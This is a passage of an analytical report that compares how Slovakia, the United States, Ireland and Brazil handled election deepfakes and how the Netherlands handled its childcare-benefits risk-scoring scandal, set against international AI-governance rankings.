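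## Faked recordings before elections in Slovakia, the United States and Ireland

A faked recording of a candidate can mislead voters only until the polls close, so regulators would have to act much faster than they did on Grok's images, which took them months. A court can later punish whoever made the recording but can't let people vote again.

*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) collects warnings that a deepfake released two or three days before the 2020 presidential vote could tip the result, but no such deepfake appeared. Faked recordings did appear shortly before a parliamentary election in Slovakia in September 2023, a primary in New Hampshire in January 2024 and a presidential election in Ireland in October 2025. Brazil's 2026 campaign adds a fourth case, in a country whose electoral court can order deepfakes deleted.

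| Country | When the fake appeared | Oxford rank, 2025 edition | Responsible AI rank, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | September 2023 | 73 | 32 |
| United States | January 2024 | 1 | 27 |
| Ireland | October 2025 | 17 | 3 |
| Brazil | August and September 2026 | 22 | 11 |

Only Brazil's ranks clearly predate the incident on both ratings. The Responsible AI index stopped collecting evidence in September 2025, shortly before the Irish video appeared, but Oxford Insights published its 2025 edition two months after the video. The United States also ranked first in the Oxford edition of December 2023, the month before the New Hampshire calls, so its Oxford rank doesn't depend on how it responded to them. Its Responsible AI rank might, because that index could credit the country for rules it made in reaction to the calls. The comparison is weakest for Slovakia. Its rank of 73rd comes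 from an edition published two years after its incident, and Oxford Insights changed what the index measures in between, so the rank is only a rough approximation of Slovakia's 2023 rating.

### Slovakia, two days before the vote

The clip that circulated in Slovakia lasted two minutes and 13 seconds. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the newspaper Denník N, while voices resembling theirs discussed buying votes in Roma settlements. The sound was poor and the clip had subtitles, according to VSquare's *Slovak Election Targeted by Pro-Kremlin Deepfake Hoax*. The International Press Institute's *Fake Voices of Europe* describes how the clip spread on Thursday 28 September, two days before the vote.

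| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.04 am | Someone creates the clip, according to its metadata |
| 12.05 pm | Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posts it on the messaging service Telegram |
| 3.05 pm | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook, where it finds its largest audience |
| 3.20 pm | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link, and her newspaper reports it to the police |
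| 3.58 pm | Denník N posts that the clip is a hoax |
| 4.41 pm | The police post a warning about manipulated videos and recordings |
| 9.51 pm | The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Facebook's owner Meta, publishes a longer analysis |

The police responded quickly, publishing their warning 81 minutes after Tódová first saw the clip and a little over four and a half hours after Harabin posted it. But the warning was nearly useless to a voter who had just heard the recording, because it did not identify the clip or the people in it.

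Part of the reason was Slovakia's ban on campaigning and polling in the 48 hours before an election, which had just begun when the clip appeared. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the recording, and officials could say only that it concerned the chairman of one of the parties. Denník N called it a hoax anyway, but the rule still restrained officials and cautious editors far more than it did the people spreading the clip. On the Friday evening, Russian state television broadcast an interview in which Harabin claimed there were signs that the election was rigged.

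Daniel Milo, who then ran an Interior Ministry centre against foreign influence campaigns, urged the platforms to delete or flag the clip. Facebook only flagged it, and the clip was still available on both Facebook and Telegram when the International Press Institute published its account. Meta's rules at the time covered faked video of a person speaking but not faked audio, which is probably part of the reason the clip stayed up. Ján Hargaš, a state secretary who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, also had to deal with a second fake, in which Šimečka seemed to promise higher taxes on beer. He told the Institute that the damage is done within a few hours, while the reaction takes days.

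Slovakia's media regulator does not appear in the Institute's timeline, and it had few powers at the time. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, had applied to them for about a month. National regulators gained their powers under it only in February 2024.

No one faced charges. Writing in *Slovakia*, the Coalition For Women In Journalism welcomed a prosecutor's decision to investigate, but the decision seems to have had no result. In January 2024 the prosecutor's office refused Tódová's request for an investigation. She told the Institute that the office saw no recognisable criminal offence. Neither she nor Šimečka received any redress.

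### New Hampshire and the cloned president

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire began to receive calls in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November and skip that Tuesday's Democratic primary. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, had told a calling company to start at 6.15 pm. The company had placed 9,581 calls by 7.12 pm, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services in the United States. Kramer wrote the script and got an acquaintance to produce the voice with commercial software for $150.

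The calls seemed to come from the phone of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot. She complained to the state attorney general's office at 9.11 the next morning. The White House confirmed that day that the call was fake, and the attorney general's office said it was investigating. The calls had ended the night before, so officials could only warn people before Tuesday and try to find the caller.

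US investigators found Kramer by tracing the calls back to their source. On 31 January, an industry group that traces illegal calls answered an FCC subpoena and identified Lingo Telecom as the first phone company in the chain. Lingo pointed to Life Corp., which pointed to its sister company Voice Broadcasting, which had been working for Kramer. This worked because phone companies keep records and have to hand them over. Slovak investigators had no such records to follow. The Telegram channel from which Harabin had forwarded the clip was gone, and his spokesman told the Institute that sharing it was a private decision.

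On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC issued a binding ruling that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices made with AI. In May it proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer, and in September it imposed the fine in full after he failed to respond. The fine was based on a caller ID law, not on the AI ruling. That law forbids displaying a misleading number with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the caller says, so Kramer would have owed the same amount if a person had imitated the voice.

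The phone company, Lingo, received a smaller penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two FCC Actions on AI* (2024) describes a potential $2 million fine for passing on the calls without properly vouching for the caller's number. Fortune (2024) reported that Lingo denied any part in producing the calls and said it had complied with the rules. It settled for $1 million in August 2024.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. A jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. He said afterwards that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

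The United States, which ranks first in the Oxford index, took the strongest formal measures of the first three cases, but the person who admitted making the calls had still neither gone to prison nor paid the fine. Voters who received the calls got no money, which is normal because federal fines go to the Treasury. The FCC's ruling did change the rules, and in 2024 New Hampshire also made fraudulent use of deepfakes a crime.

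### Ireland and the candidate who had not withdrawn

On Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, an account called RTÉ News AI posted a fake bulletin from the national broadcaster. A deepfake of a real newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the favourite, had left the race, and a deepfake of Connolly confirmed it with regret. A deepfake of the political correspondent then said that Friday's election would not take place and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, wrote that he had checked other news sites before thinking to check the video's source, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*.

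The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that the video was on Facebook for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views and 200 shares. It also spread on X. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025) reports that the video carried a label marking it as synthetic on YouTube but not on Facebook.

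Sources disagree about who got the video removed. The Irish Times credits a call from another newspaper, the Irish Independent, while the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* credits the Electoral Commission. The Irish Examiner's *Stopping deepfake videos from going viral is like 'whack-a-mole'* reports that Art O'Leary, the commission's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that his staff spotted the video at 10.30 pm and alerted Meta before midnight. He told the committee that the account was gone by the time people got out of bed. He also said his staff had caught the video within minutes of its appearance.

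These claims conflict. If the commission caught the video within minutes and it stayed up for almost 12 hours, Meta removed it at about ten in the morning, some ten hours after the warning. If the account was gone by breakfast time, the video had been up for several hours before the commission saw it. Either way, Irish voters had much longer to watch it than O'Leary suggests.

He then told the committee, "We have no regulatory authority here," and said the commission had no ability to investigate. The commission used special contacts at the platforms, and Meta chose to help. Parliament had passed such powers in 2022. Part 5 of the Electoral Reform Act would let the commission monitor and investigate election disinformation, but the government had not brought it into force, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue pointed out a week after the vote. Connolly lodged her complaint with this commission,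 according to Pinsent Masons' *Irish presidential deepfake row raises need for better persona protection rights*.

Unlike the body that spotted the video, the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has powers over platforms under the Digital Services Act. It asked Meta what it had done and reminded it of its obligations. But its chairman, Jeremy Godfrey, told the committee that asking for a takedown was not the regulator's role, according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. The regulator would evaluate the platforms' conduct and send the result to the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms.

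The campaign's other fakes give a better idea of how the platforms responded to requests. O'Brien and Culloty work for EDMO Ireland, a group of academics and fact-checkers that monitored the election. Their *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (2026) lists 177 items that the group flagged through a special channel for urgent reports.

| Type of item | Flagged | Acted on |
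|---|---|---|
| Illegal content, mostly photographs of ballots | 49 | 49 |
| Election disinformation | 85 | 13 |
| AI-made election content | 26 | 13 |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 |
| Incitement to violence and political adverts | 4 | 3 |

YouTube acted on eight of its nine AI items, mostly by adding a label. Facebook and Instagram acted on none of their five, although Meta says it forbids AI impersonations of real people. The most useful finding for a government is in the top rows, which show that platforms dealt with everything that was illegal under Irish law but with half or less of what only broke their own terms. A photograph of a ballot is easier to judge than a dubious claim, so illegality may not explain the whole gap.

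Irish rules have hardly changed since. In April 2026 the Electoral Commission reviewed the election and made five recommendations, on free registration by post, invalid ballots, polling station notices, data forms and its own access as an observer (Coimisiún Toghcháin, *Progress in Disability Access to Polling Welcomed*, 2026). None of them concerns deepfakes, perhaps because the review covers the administration of the vote. A bill to protect people's voice and image was already before parliament when the video appeared. Its sponsor, Malcolm Byrne, called on the government to speed it up, but he was prompted by Grok's sexual images rather than the video, according to Spearman's *Call to fast track Bill to criminalise AI deepfakes*.

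### Brazil's court and its own deepfake rule

In Brazil, a single body, the Superior Electoral Court, runs the elections, writes the campaign rules and judges breaches of them. In 2024 it banned synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person in order to help or harm a candidacy. The ban applies even if the person shown has agreed (Superior Electoral Court, 2026). For the general election of October 2026, the court added a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, during which nobody may post altered content showing candidates (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). Brazil's blackout restricts the fakes themselves, whereas Slovakia's silence period stopped officials and journalists from talking about one.

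The court applied the rule to two videos involving the presidential candidate Flávio Bolsonaro. In August it ordered the removal of an AI-made video that placed him alongside the banker Daniel Vorcaro, according to OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). On 22 September, 12 days before the first round, it ordered Bolsonaro, under threat of a fine, to delete a deepfake that linked President Lula's son to the theft of social security money, as TARDE's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026) reports. Unlike the Slovak and Irish fakes, this one came from a candidate's own campaign, so the court knew whom to order to delete it. That makes the case easier than the others, and neither Brazilian video appeared in the last days before a vote.

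The rule has not been applied in every case. At a party convention in July, an AI version of Jair Bolsonaro, Flávio's father and a former president, appeared to ask the audience to support his son. The court voted 4–3 in September not to punish this, since the clip was for a private event before the candidacy was official. It also voted 5–2 on what counts as a deepfake in political advertising, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026). More than 50 pending cases depended on that ruling, some about simulated endorsements and others about opinion polls that never took place (Jornal de Brasília, *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações*, 2026). By August, videos of invented voters declaring their choice for president had 7.4 million views on TikTok (Ferreira, *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem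 campanha no TikTok*, 2026).

The power to delete deepfakes quickly during a campaign also lets courts delete satire. The account that posted the Vorcaro video calls itself "Brasil Sátira do Poder", roughly "Brazil, Satire of Power". The objection to the Malaysian and Indonesian blocks of Grok is similar, but Brazil's orders come from judges and apply to single videos.

### The four responses compared

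| | Slovakia | United States | Ireland | Brazil (video of 22 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official act | Police warning, 4½ hours after the first post | State investigation, the next day | Electoral Commission alerts Meta the same night | Court order, 12 days before the vote |
| Legal force | None | FCC ruling, $6 million fine, acquittal at trial | None | Binding, with a fine for disobedience |
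| Did the harm stop? | No, the clip stayed up | The calls ended by themselves | Facebook removed the video after almost 12 hours | The court ordered deletion |
| Redress | None | None for voters | Removal only | Deletion |
| Later rules | None specific to the clip | FCC ruling, state deepfake crime | None by the April 2026 review | Definition of a deepfake |

As with Grok, how closely the results match the ratings depends on which row of the table is compared. Among the first three countries, Ireland was the fastest, followed by Slovakia and the United States. The rank correlation between speed and the ratings is −0.5 for the Oxford index and 0.5 for the Responsible AI index. If the Irish video went up several hours before the commission saw it, Ireland and Slovakia were about equally fast, and the correlations fall to −0.87 and zero.

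The comparison of legal force can also include Brazil. Brazil and the United States issued binding measures, while Ireland and Slovakia did not. Issuing binding measures has a correlation of 0.45 with a country's Oxford index score and exactly zero with its Responsible AI index score. The zero is awkward because the Responsible AI index is the one that should reflect redress and enforcement. But with only four countries, neither figure proves anything.

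Ireland has the best Governance score on the Oxford index, yet its Electoral Commission had to ask Meta for voluntary help because it could not order the company to act. Ireland's parliament had passed a law that the government never brought into force, and such a law looks much like a working one when frameworks are counted. Brazil ranks below Ireland on both ratings, but it had an institution that could give orders.

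### Whether the fakes changed votes

The election results are weak evidence of how well each country responded. Connolly won easily and Biden won the New Hampshire primary as a write-in candidate, while Šimečka lost. But how much damage a fake does depends on how many people see it, how close the race is and how ready voters are to believe it, and officials control little of that in the last few days before a vote.

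The Slovak recording is the most plausible case of a fake changing a result. Šimečka's party had been leading in polls, but after the clip spread, Robert Fico's Smer party won by 22.9% to just under 18%. Newspapers asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) gives several reasons to doubt it. Fico's supporters distrust pollsters and often refuse to talk to them, so the polls probably understated his support. Pro-Russian websites had been spreading their message in Slovakia since at least 2010. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and over half already believed stories about rigged elections. Sympathy for Russia is long-standing, and fatigue with the war in Ukraine was growing.

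The clip cannot explain the gap between the count and the exit polls that put Šimečka ahead, although much of the speculation rested on those polls. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, and by then the clip had been circulating for two days, so the polls would already reflect any effect it had on those voters. The gap must therefore come from a polling error, which the director of one polling firm admitted the day after the election.

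The clip may still have lost Progressive Slovakia some votes before polling day. The party finished about five percentage points behind Smer. To close that gap by moving people straight to Smer, the clip would have had to move about 2.5% of all voters, or one in eight of those who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia. If it only drove them to other parties, it would have had to drive off more than one in five. Either would be a very large effect for a badly made recording in two days.

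De Nadal and Jančárik make this argument without measuring the clip's effect or surveying people who had heard it. They also warn against assuming that it did nothing, because researchers cannot see how far something spreads on private messaging channels and because prominent politicians shared the fake as if it were real. The clip probably did not decide the election, but nobody knows how many votes were lost because of it.

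The other two cases are easier to judge. The New Hampshire campaign placed 9,581 calls, and Biden won by more than 50,000 votes. In Ireland, Connolly led Humphreys by 38% to 20% in a poll the week before the election. The EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 election* claims that the video caused significant confusion, and some of the people who commented under it seemed to believe it. But Irish voters cast around 1.65 million ballots, so an 18-point lead amounts to some 300,000 votes. Even if each of the video's 30,000 Facebook views had been a different voter, fewer than two in a hundred voters would have seen it there. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that Vijay Rangarajan, who runs Britain's Electoral Commission, predicted that a similar video in a British election would move a significant number of votes. He might be right about a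 close race, but the Irish result is not evidence for his prediction.

Hungary shows that the harm from AI disinformation can depend little on how the government responds. In October 2025 the prime minister's chief political aide published a video in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar seemed to promise pension cuts. Magyar called it a deepfake and said he would file a criminal complaint, Reuters reported. EDMO's analysts found that the governing party, Fidesz, then exploited AI disinformation to a degree not yet seen in any other EU country. Fidesz lost heavily in April 2026, when Magyar's party took 55.8% of the domestic list vote. According to Political Capital's *Why State-Sponsored Disinformation Can Fail*, anti-Ukrainian messages still mobilised the party's base but persuaded few others. A test that used election results to measure harm would count this as a successful government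 response, even though the government's side was publishing the material.

### Learning between 2023 and 2026

Unlike Grok's pictures, the four fakes were spread over three years, so Ireland had two years to learn from Slovakia. If Ireland did better, that may be because its fake came later.

In 2024 the European Commission gave platforms guidance on protecting elections, and Ireland's Electoral Commission published its own on deceptive AI content. Before the European Parliament elections that June, platforms and monitoring groups set up the channel for urgent reports that EDMO Ireland later used. O'Brien and Culloty record that the channel had been opened for elections in six other European countries by the time Ireland voted. Slovak officials had none of this in September 2023. Since the EU shares these tools among its members, a Slovak election in 2025 would have had them too, whatever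 Slovakia's rank.

Other facts count against learning as the explanation. The powers Ireland lacked date from 2022, before the Slovak clip, and were still not in force after two years of warnings. The platform representatives whom EDMO Ireland met often knew little about the Irish election and could not explain their own decisions. The two fakes also differed, since the Irish one came from an account that broke a plain rule by impersonating a broadcaster, while the Slovak one was an audio clip that real politicians posted under their own names. Meta might well have removed the Irish account even in 2023 and left the Slovak clip up even in 2025.

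With four cases, nothing can separate a country's rating from the date of its fake and the type of fake it faced.

Britain, third on the Oxford index, is now learning from Ireland. Rangarajan cited the Connolly video when he described a system, still under development, that is meant to alert candidates to significant deepfakes within three hours of posting. In Slovakia, a Facebook user happened to alert Tódová almost that quickly, three hours and 15 minutes after Harabin's post, but the clip stayed online. An alert helps a candidate deny a fake sooner, but somebody still needs the power to have it taken down.

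## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands ranks fourth in the 2025 Oxford index and fifth in the 2026 Responsible AI index, even after Adams and colleagues deducted points for its government's misuse of AI. Yet its tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, with the help of software that scored their applications for childcare benefit. The harm built up over years, rather than within days as with the fake election recordings, and the state is still paying compensation.

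### How the authority picked out parents

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay a registered day-care centre, from a third of the cost for high earners to 96% for the poorest. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so it always has to ask some parents for money back. In 2013 it began to use a "risk classification model" to find applications that might be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructed how the model worked, mainly from an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and from parliamentary papers.

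1. The model's developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with others that they had judged incorrect. From this they derived several dozen risk factors. Part of the model could also adjust itself to new data without a programmer changing it.
2. An application earned points for each factor it met, and some factors earned more than others. The total was its risk score.
3. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, and the authority suspended the parents' payments at once.
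4. The civil servant could not see which factors had produced the score. Officials asked parents for more evidence but often refused to tell them what was missing.
5. The civil servant could then label the parent a fraudster, however small the error.

So the software selected people for checks, which also stopped their payments, and officials decided who was a fraudster. The software's selection was not neutral. If officials had checked some groups more closely in the past, those groups would have supplied more of the "incorrect" examples, and the model would have learned to rate them as higher risk.

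One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher. The Dutch government told Amnesty International in 2021 that looking at citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since citizenship changed the score.

Press accounts usually describe the factor differently. A Politico article in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI harm, repeats the newspaper Trouw's finding that dual nationality was a big risk indicator. But a parent with both Dutch and Moroccan passports is a Dutch citizen and would have got no points on the yes/no question. Dual nationality may still have played a role, because officials also ran their own searches by nationality, and the Data Protection Authority could not rule out that they had retrieved second nationalities too.

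Officials did not need a risk model for those searches. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, at least 40 for every suspect. Some civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to be picked for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often in tax office's fraud witch hunt* (2022). Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, so the citizenship question can't explain the whole difference. Low income, the officials' searches and other factors that are correlated with a migrant background could have contributed.

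### How a small error became a large debt

The checks would have done far less damage under a milder repayment rule. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefits if a parent had missed a signature on the childcare contract or failed to pay the full compulsory personal contribution on time.

A hypothetical low-income family has childcare costs of €20,000 a year. The benefit covers 96%, or €19,200, and the parents owe the other €800 but can prove they paid only €700. A proportionate rule would recalculate the benefit on costs of €19,900 and ask for €96 back. The Dutch authority would have asked for all €19,200. A high-income family with the same costs and the same mistake would have owed about €6,700, because it had received a smaller benefit.

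Officials then made the debt harder to pay. If a parent labelled a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000 in total, the authority assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. These parents could not repay in instalments. According to the parliamentary committee that Amnesty International cites, officials adopted the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some parents divorced.

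The scandal would probably have happened without the algorithm, though to different families. If officials had picked parents at random, anyone with a missing signature would still have faced a demand for full repayment. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, parents who were wrongly selected would have had their payments suspended and a difficult few months, but rarely a debt of tens of thousands of euros. The model mostly affected who was harmed, and the law and the officials determined how badly. The scandal still counts as an AI incident because indirect harm is enough to qualify.

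The scandal now has almost 44,000 recognised victims, but this number doesn't show how many people the algorithm harmed, because the law and the officials did so much of the damage. Assessors look for five signs that the authority was biased against a parent, such as stopping the benefit without an individual assessment or rejecting it for the slightest irregularity, and a high risk score is not one of them.

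### Warnings, 2014 to 2020

Amnesty International documents most of the events up to January 2021.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The tax authority stops the benefits of hundreds of families in one fraud investigation, and parents begin to complain and sue |
| May–June 2016 | The National Ombudsman, the Court of Audit and a scientific council warn that the benefits system can quickly push people into serious debt |
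| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advises it to compensate the families, and her superiors do nothing |
| August 2017 | The ombudsman finds that the authority treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness |
| 2018 | Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, bring the affair to public attention |
| October 2019 | The Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government, abandons the all-or-nothing reading of the law |
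| December 2019 | The responsible junior minister resigns |
| July 2020 | The Data Protection Authority reports on the use of nationality, and parliament appoints a committee of inquiry |
| 17 December 2020 | The committee calls the injustice unprecedented |
| Late December 2020 | The government promises every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000 |
| 15 January 2021 | The cabinet resigns |

Until December 2020 the response was poor on nearly all five facts. Senior officials had Palmen's advice, a clear internal warning, in March 2017, but the state took another three years and nine months to make a general promise of compensation. The ombudsman's findings were not binding. The Council of State could have stopped the harm, but it upheld the harsh reading of the law for years before reversing its position. Few families received any money in this period.

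The cabinet's resignation was a less severe penalty than it sounds, because an election was already due two months later, the prime minister's party won it, and he led the next government. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Data Protection Authority fined it €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of nationality data and €3.7 million in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. One part of the state paid these fines to another, and together they equal about a tenth of 1% of what the state had spent on redress by the end of 2025.

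### Redress, 2021 to 2026

The government promised unusually generous compensation and at first moved quickly. By June 2021, five months after the cabinet fell, 19,000 of the 42,000 parents who had come forward had received at least €30,000 after a short initial check. The full assessments, in which a caseworker goes through each benefit year with the parent, took much longer, as figures in the finance ministry's progress report show (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026).

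| Date | Parents who had applied | Full assessments completed or waived |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 |
| December 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 |
| December 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 |
| December 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 |
| December 2024 | 69,251 | 57,479 |
| December 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 |

By the end of 2025 the ministry had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and paid 43,301 of them at least €30,000. The average award was about €40,400. The ministry repays the sum the parent wrongly lost and adds 25% of it, plus €500 for every half-year that the problems lasted. A parent who lost €5,000 and had problems for ten years would be due €16,250 under this formula, little more than half the €30,000 minimum. Three in five recognised parents received no more than the minimum.

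The compensation scheme struggled to be both fast and accurate. A third of the recognised victims, 14,805 parents, had failed the short initial check and succeeded only in the full assessment, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the lower house of parliament. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports an estimate by the newspaper NRC, based on internal memos and seven people close to the assessments, that at least 20,000 parents were wrongly recognised as victims. If that estimate is right, the state paid at least €600 million to the wrong people, and the extra cases delayed help for actual victims.

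Palmen, who had warned her superiors in 2017 and is now the junior minister in charge of redress, rejects this account. She argued in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that the old records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not how a parent replied. She also refuses to redo the assessments, because that would cause great unrest among parents. Her reason is humane, but without new assessments NRC's figure remains neither confirmed nor disproved.

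The law sets deadlines for the ministry's decisions, and parents can go to court when it misses them. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the ministry 17,937 times to decide by a set date. It missed the date in 14,083 of those cases, nearly four in five, even though it often had to pay the parent a penalty for each day of delay. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties were no longer an effective incentive. Palmen accepted that the system had been unable to help so many parents on time and had therefore not complied with the law.

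Parents whose losses exceeded their award can claim further damages, such as for lost income or a lost home. This is now the slowest part of the compensation process. The committee that used to handle these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government moved parents to two other routes: a foundation that settles claims after hearing the parent's story, and a government website with standard amounts. Parents had filed more than 20,000 claims by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000. Four in five choose the foundation, although the website is three times as fast. The foundation completes around 300 claims a month and needs to reach 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

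The official target is to finish the recovery operation by the end of 2027. *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that the government is expected to miss this target and that each extra year would cost about €200 million. In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill that sets clearer steps and deadlines for municipalities' support to victims (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). That support will continue until 2030.

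The state had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, out of a total budget of €11.3 billion. Only €1.7 billion of the spending was compensation under the main scheme. The rest went on items such as debt relief, municipal support, separate schemes for children and former partners, and administration.

### Setting the response against the rating

No rating is old enough to be tested on how the Dutch state handled the first complaints, but the 2019 edition of the Oxford index can be compared with later events. *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019) relied mostly on data from 2016 to 2018, before the Council of State changed course and the government promised compensation. It ranked the Netherlands 14th of 194 countries, with 7.659 points out of 11.

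Only one of the 11 equally weighted indicators behind the score, whether the country had a data protection law, directly concerned protecting people from the state's use of their data. The others included the quality of online public services, the number of AI start-ups and how far government purchasing encouraged innovation. Miller and Stirling warned that AI in public services could be "at worst, very dangerous" without care for ethics and safety, but they were measuring readiness to use it. The tax authority was ready in that sense, since it had the data and software to score every application in the country, but it used them in ways that harmed people.

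A country ranked 14th should respond better than most, and the Dutch response fits that expectation on money but not on speed. One country can't establish a correlation, though, and the natural comparison is with other states that sent out false debts, such as Australia, which ranked three places higher in 2019 and had its own scandal, Robodebt.

The recent rankings were made after the scandal, so they can't show whether ratings predicted how the Netherlands would handle it. The country may owe part of its fifth place to reforms it made after the scandal. In December 2022 the government opened a public register of the algorithms its agencies use, as Amnesty International had recommended a year earlier. In January 2023 the Data Protection Authority set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, with about €1 million for its first year. Adams and colleagues found that fewer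 than one in five countries require governments to disclose their own algorithms, and that only 28 have independent oversight bodies.

### Did Dutch practice change?

Both reforms are weaker than they appear. The register opened without a legal duty to list anything, and the new department mostly studies risks and brings other regulators together. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in February 2024 that the scandal could happen again unless officials fundamentally changed how they treat people's constitutional rights (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*).

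Since June 2026 the benefits service has explained in its decisions to parents how it calculated the amount, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) of 6 July. This would have helped the parents who could not find out what they had done wrong, but the explanation does not cover why the authority picked them for a check.

The best evidence on practice comes from DUO, the agency that pays student grants. From 2012 it used a risk profile to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The profile assigned risk by age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Although it did not use nationality, these criteria led it to select far more students with a migrant background. Journalists exposed this in June 2023, the government apologised in March 2024, and in November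 2024 it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

DUO's students waited 17 months from exposure to a promise of repayment, an improvement on the three years and four months the parents waited, counting from the ombudsman's report. But the profile had been running for 11 years when journalists found it, including more than two years after a cabinet had resigned over the childcare case. As in that case, outsiders found the problem. Removing nationality from the model would not have helped, because the model did not include it.

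### Two readings of the same case

On one reading, the scandal counts against the ratings. The Netherlands had excellent data, strong courts and many watchdogs, yet it ran a discriminatory system for years, ignored its own lawyer, and admitted what the ombudsman had told it in 2017 only after a parliamentary inquiry. On another reading, the scandal became known and led to billions in redress only because of that same capacity. Many states have no ombudsman who would publish such a report and no newspaper free to pursue it, so similar systems there may never be discovered. The Netherlands would then look worse than those states partly because its failures are more likely to be detected.

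The second reading is right about how the scandal came to light. The ombudsman, the Data Protection Authority, the press and individual members of parliament all did work that is impossible in many countries. They did it despite resistance from the administration, and that resistance has not entirely ended. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that a "data vault" at the finance ministry held sensitive documents that officials had not shared with the parliamentary inquiry, and that an independent investigation into it was under way in October 2026.

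The compensation is less convincing evidence of good government, because paying more than €11 billion depends as much on a rich treasury. The state also had to decide individual cases properly and on time, and it missed most of the deadlines that judges set.

The first reading is stronger on prevention and detection, and the DUO case supports it, because the state had good reason to look for problems there and did not. A high rank may therefore help predict whether a country's victims will eventually be heard and compensated, but the Dutch record gives little reason to think it predicts how long they will wait.

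## Automated welfare decisions in Australia and Serbia

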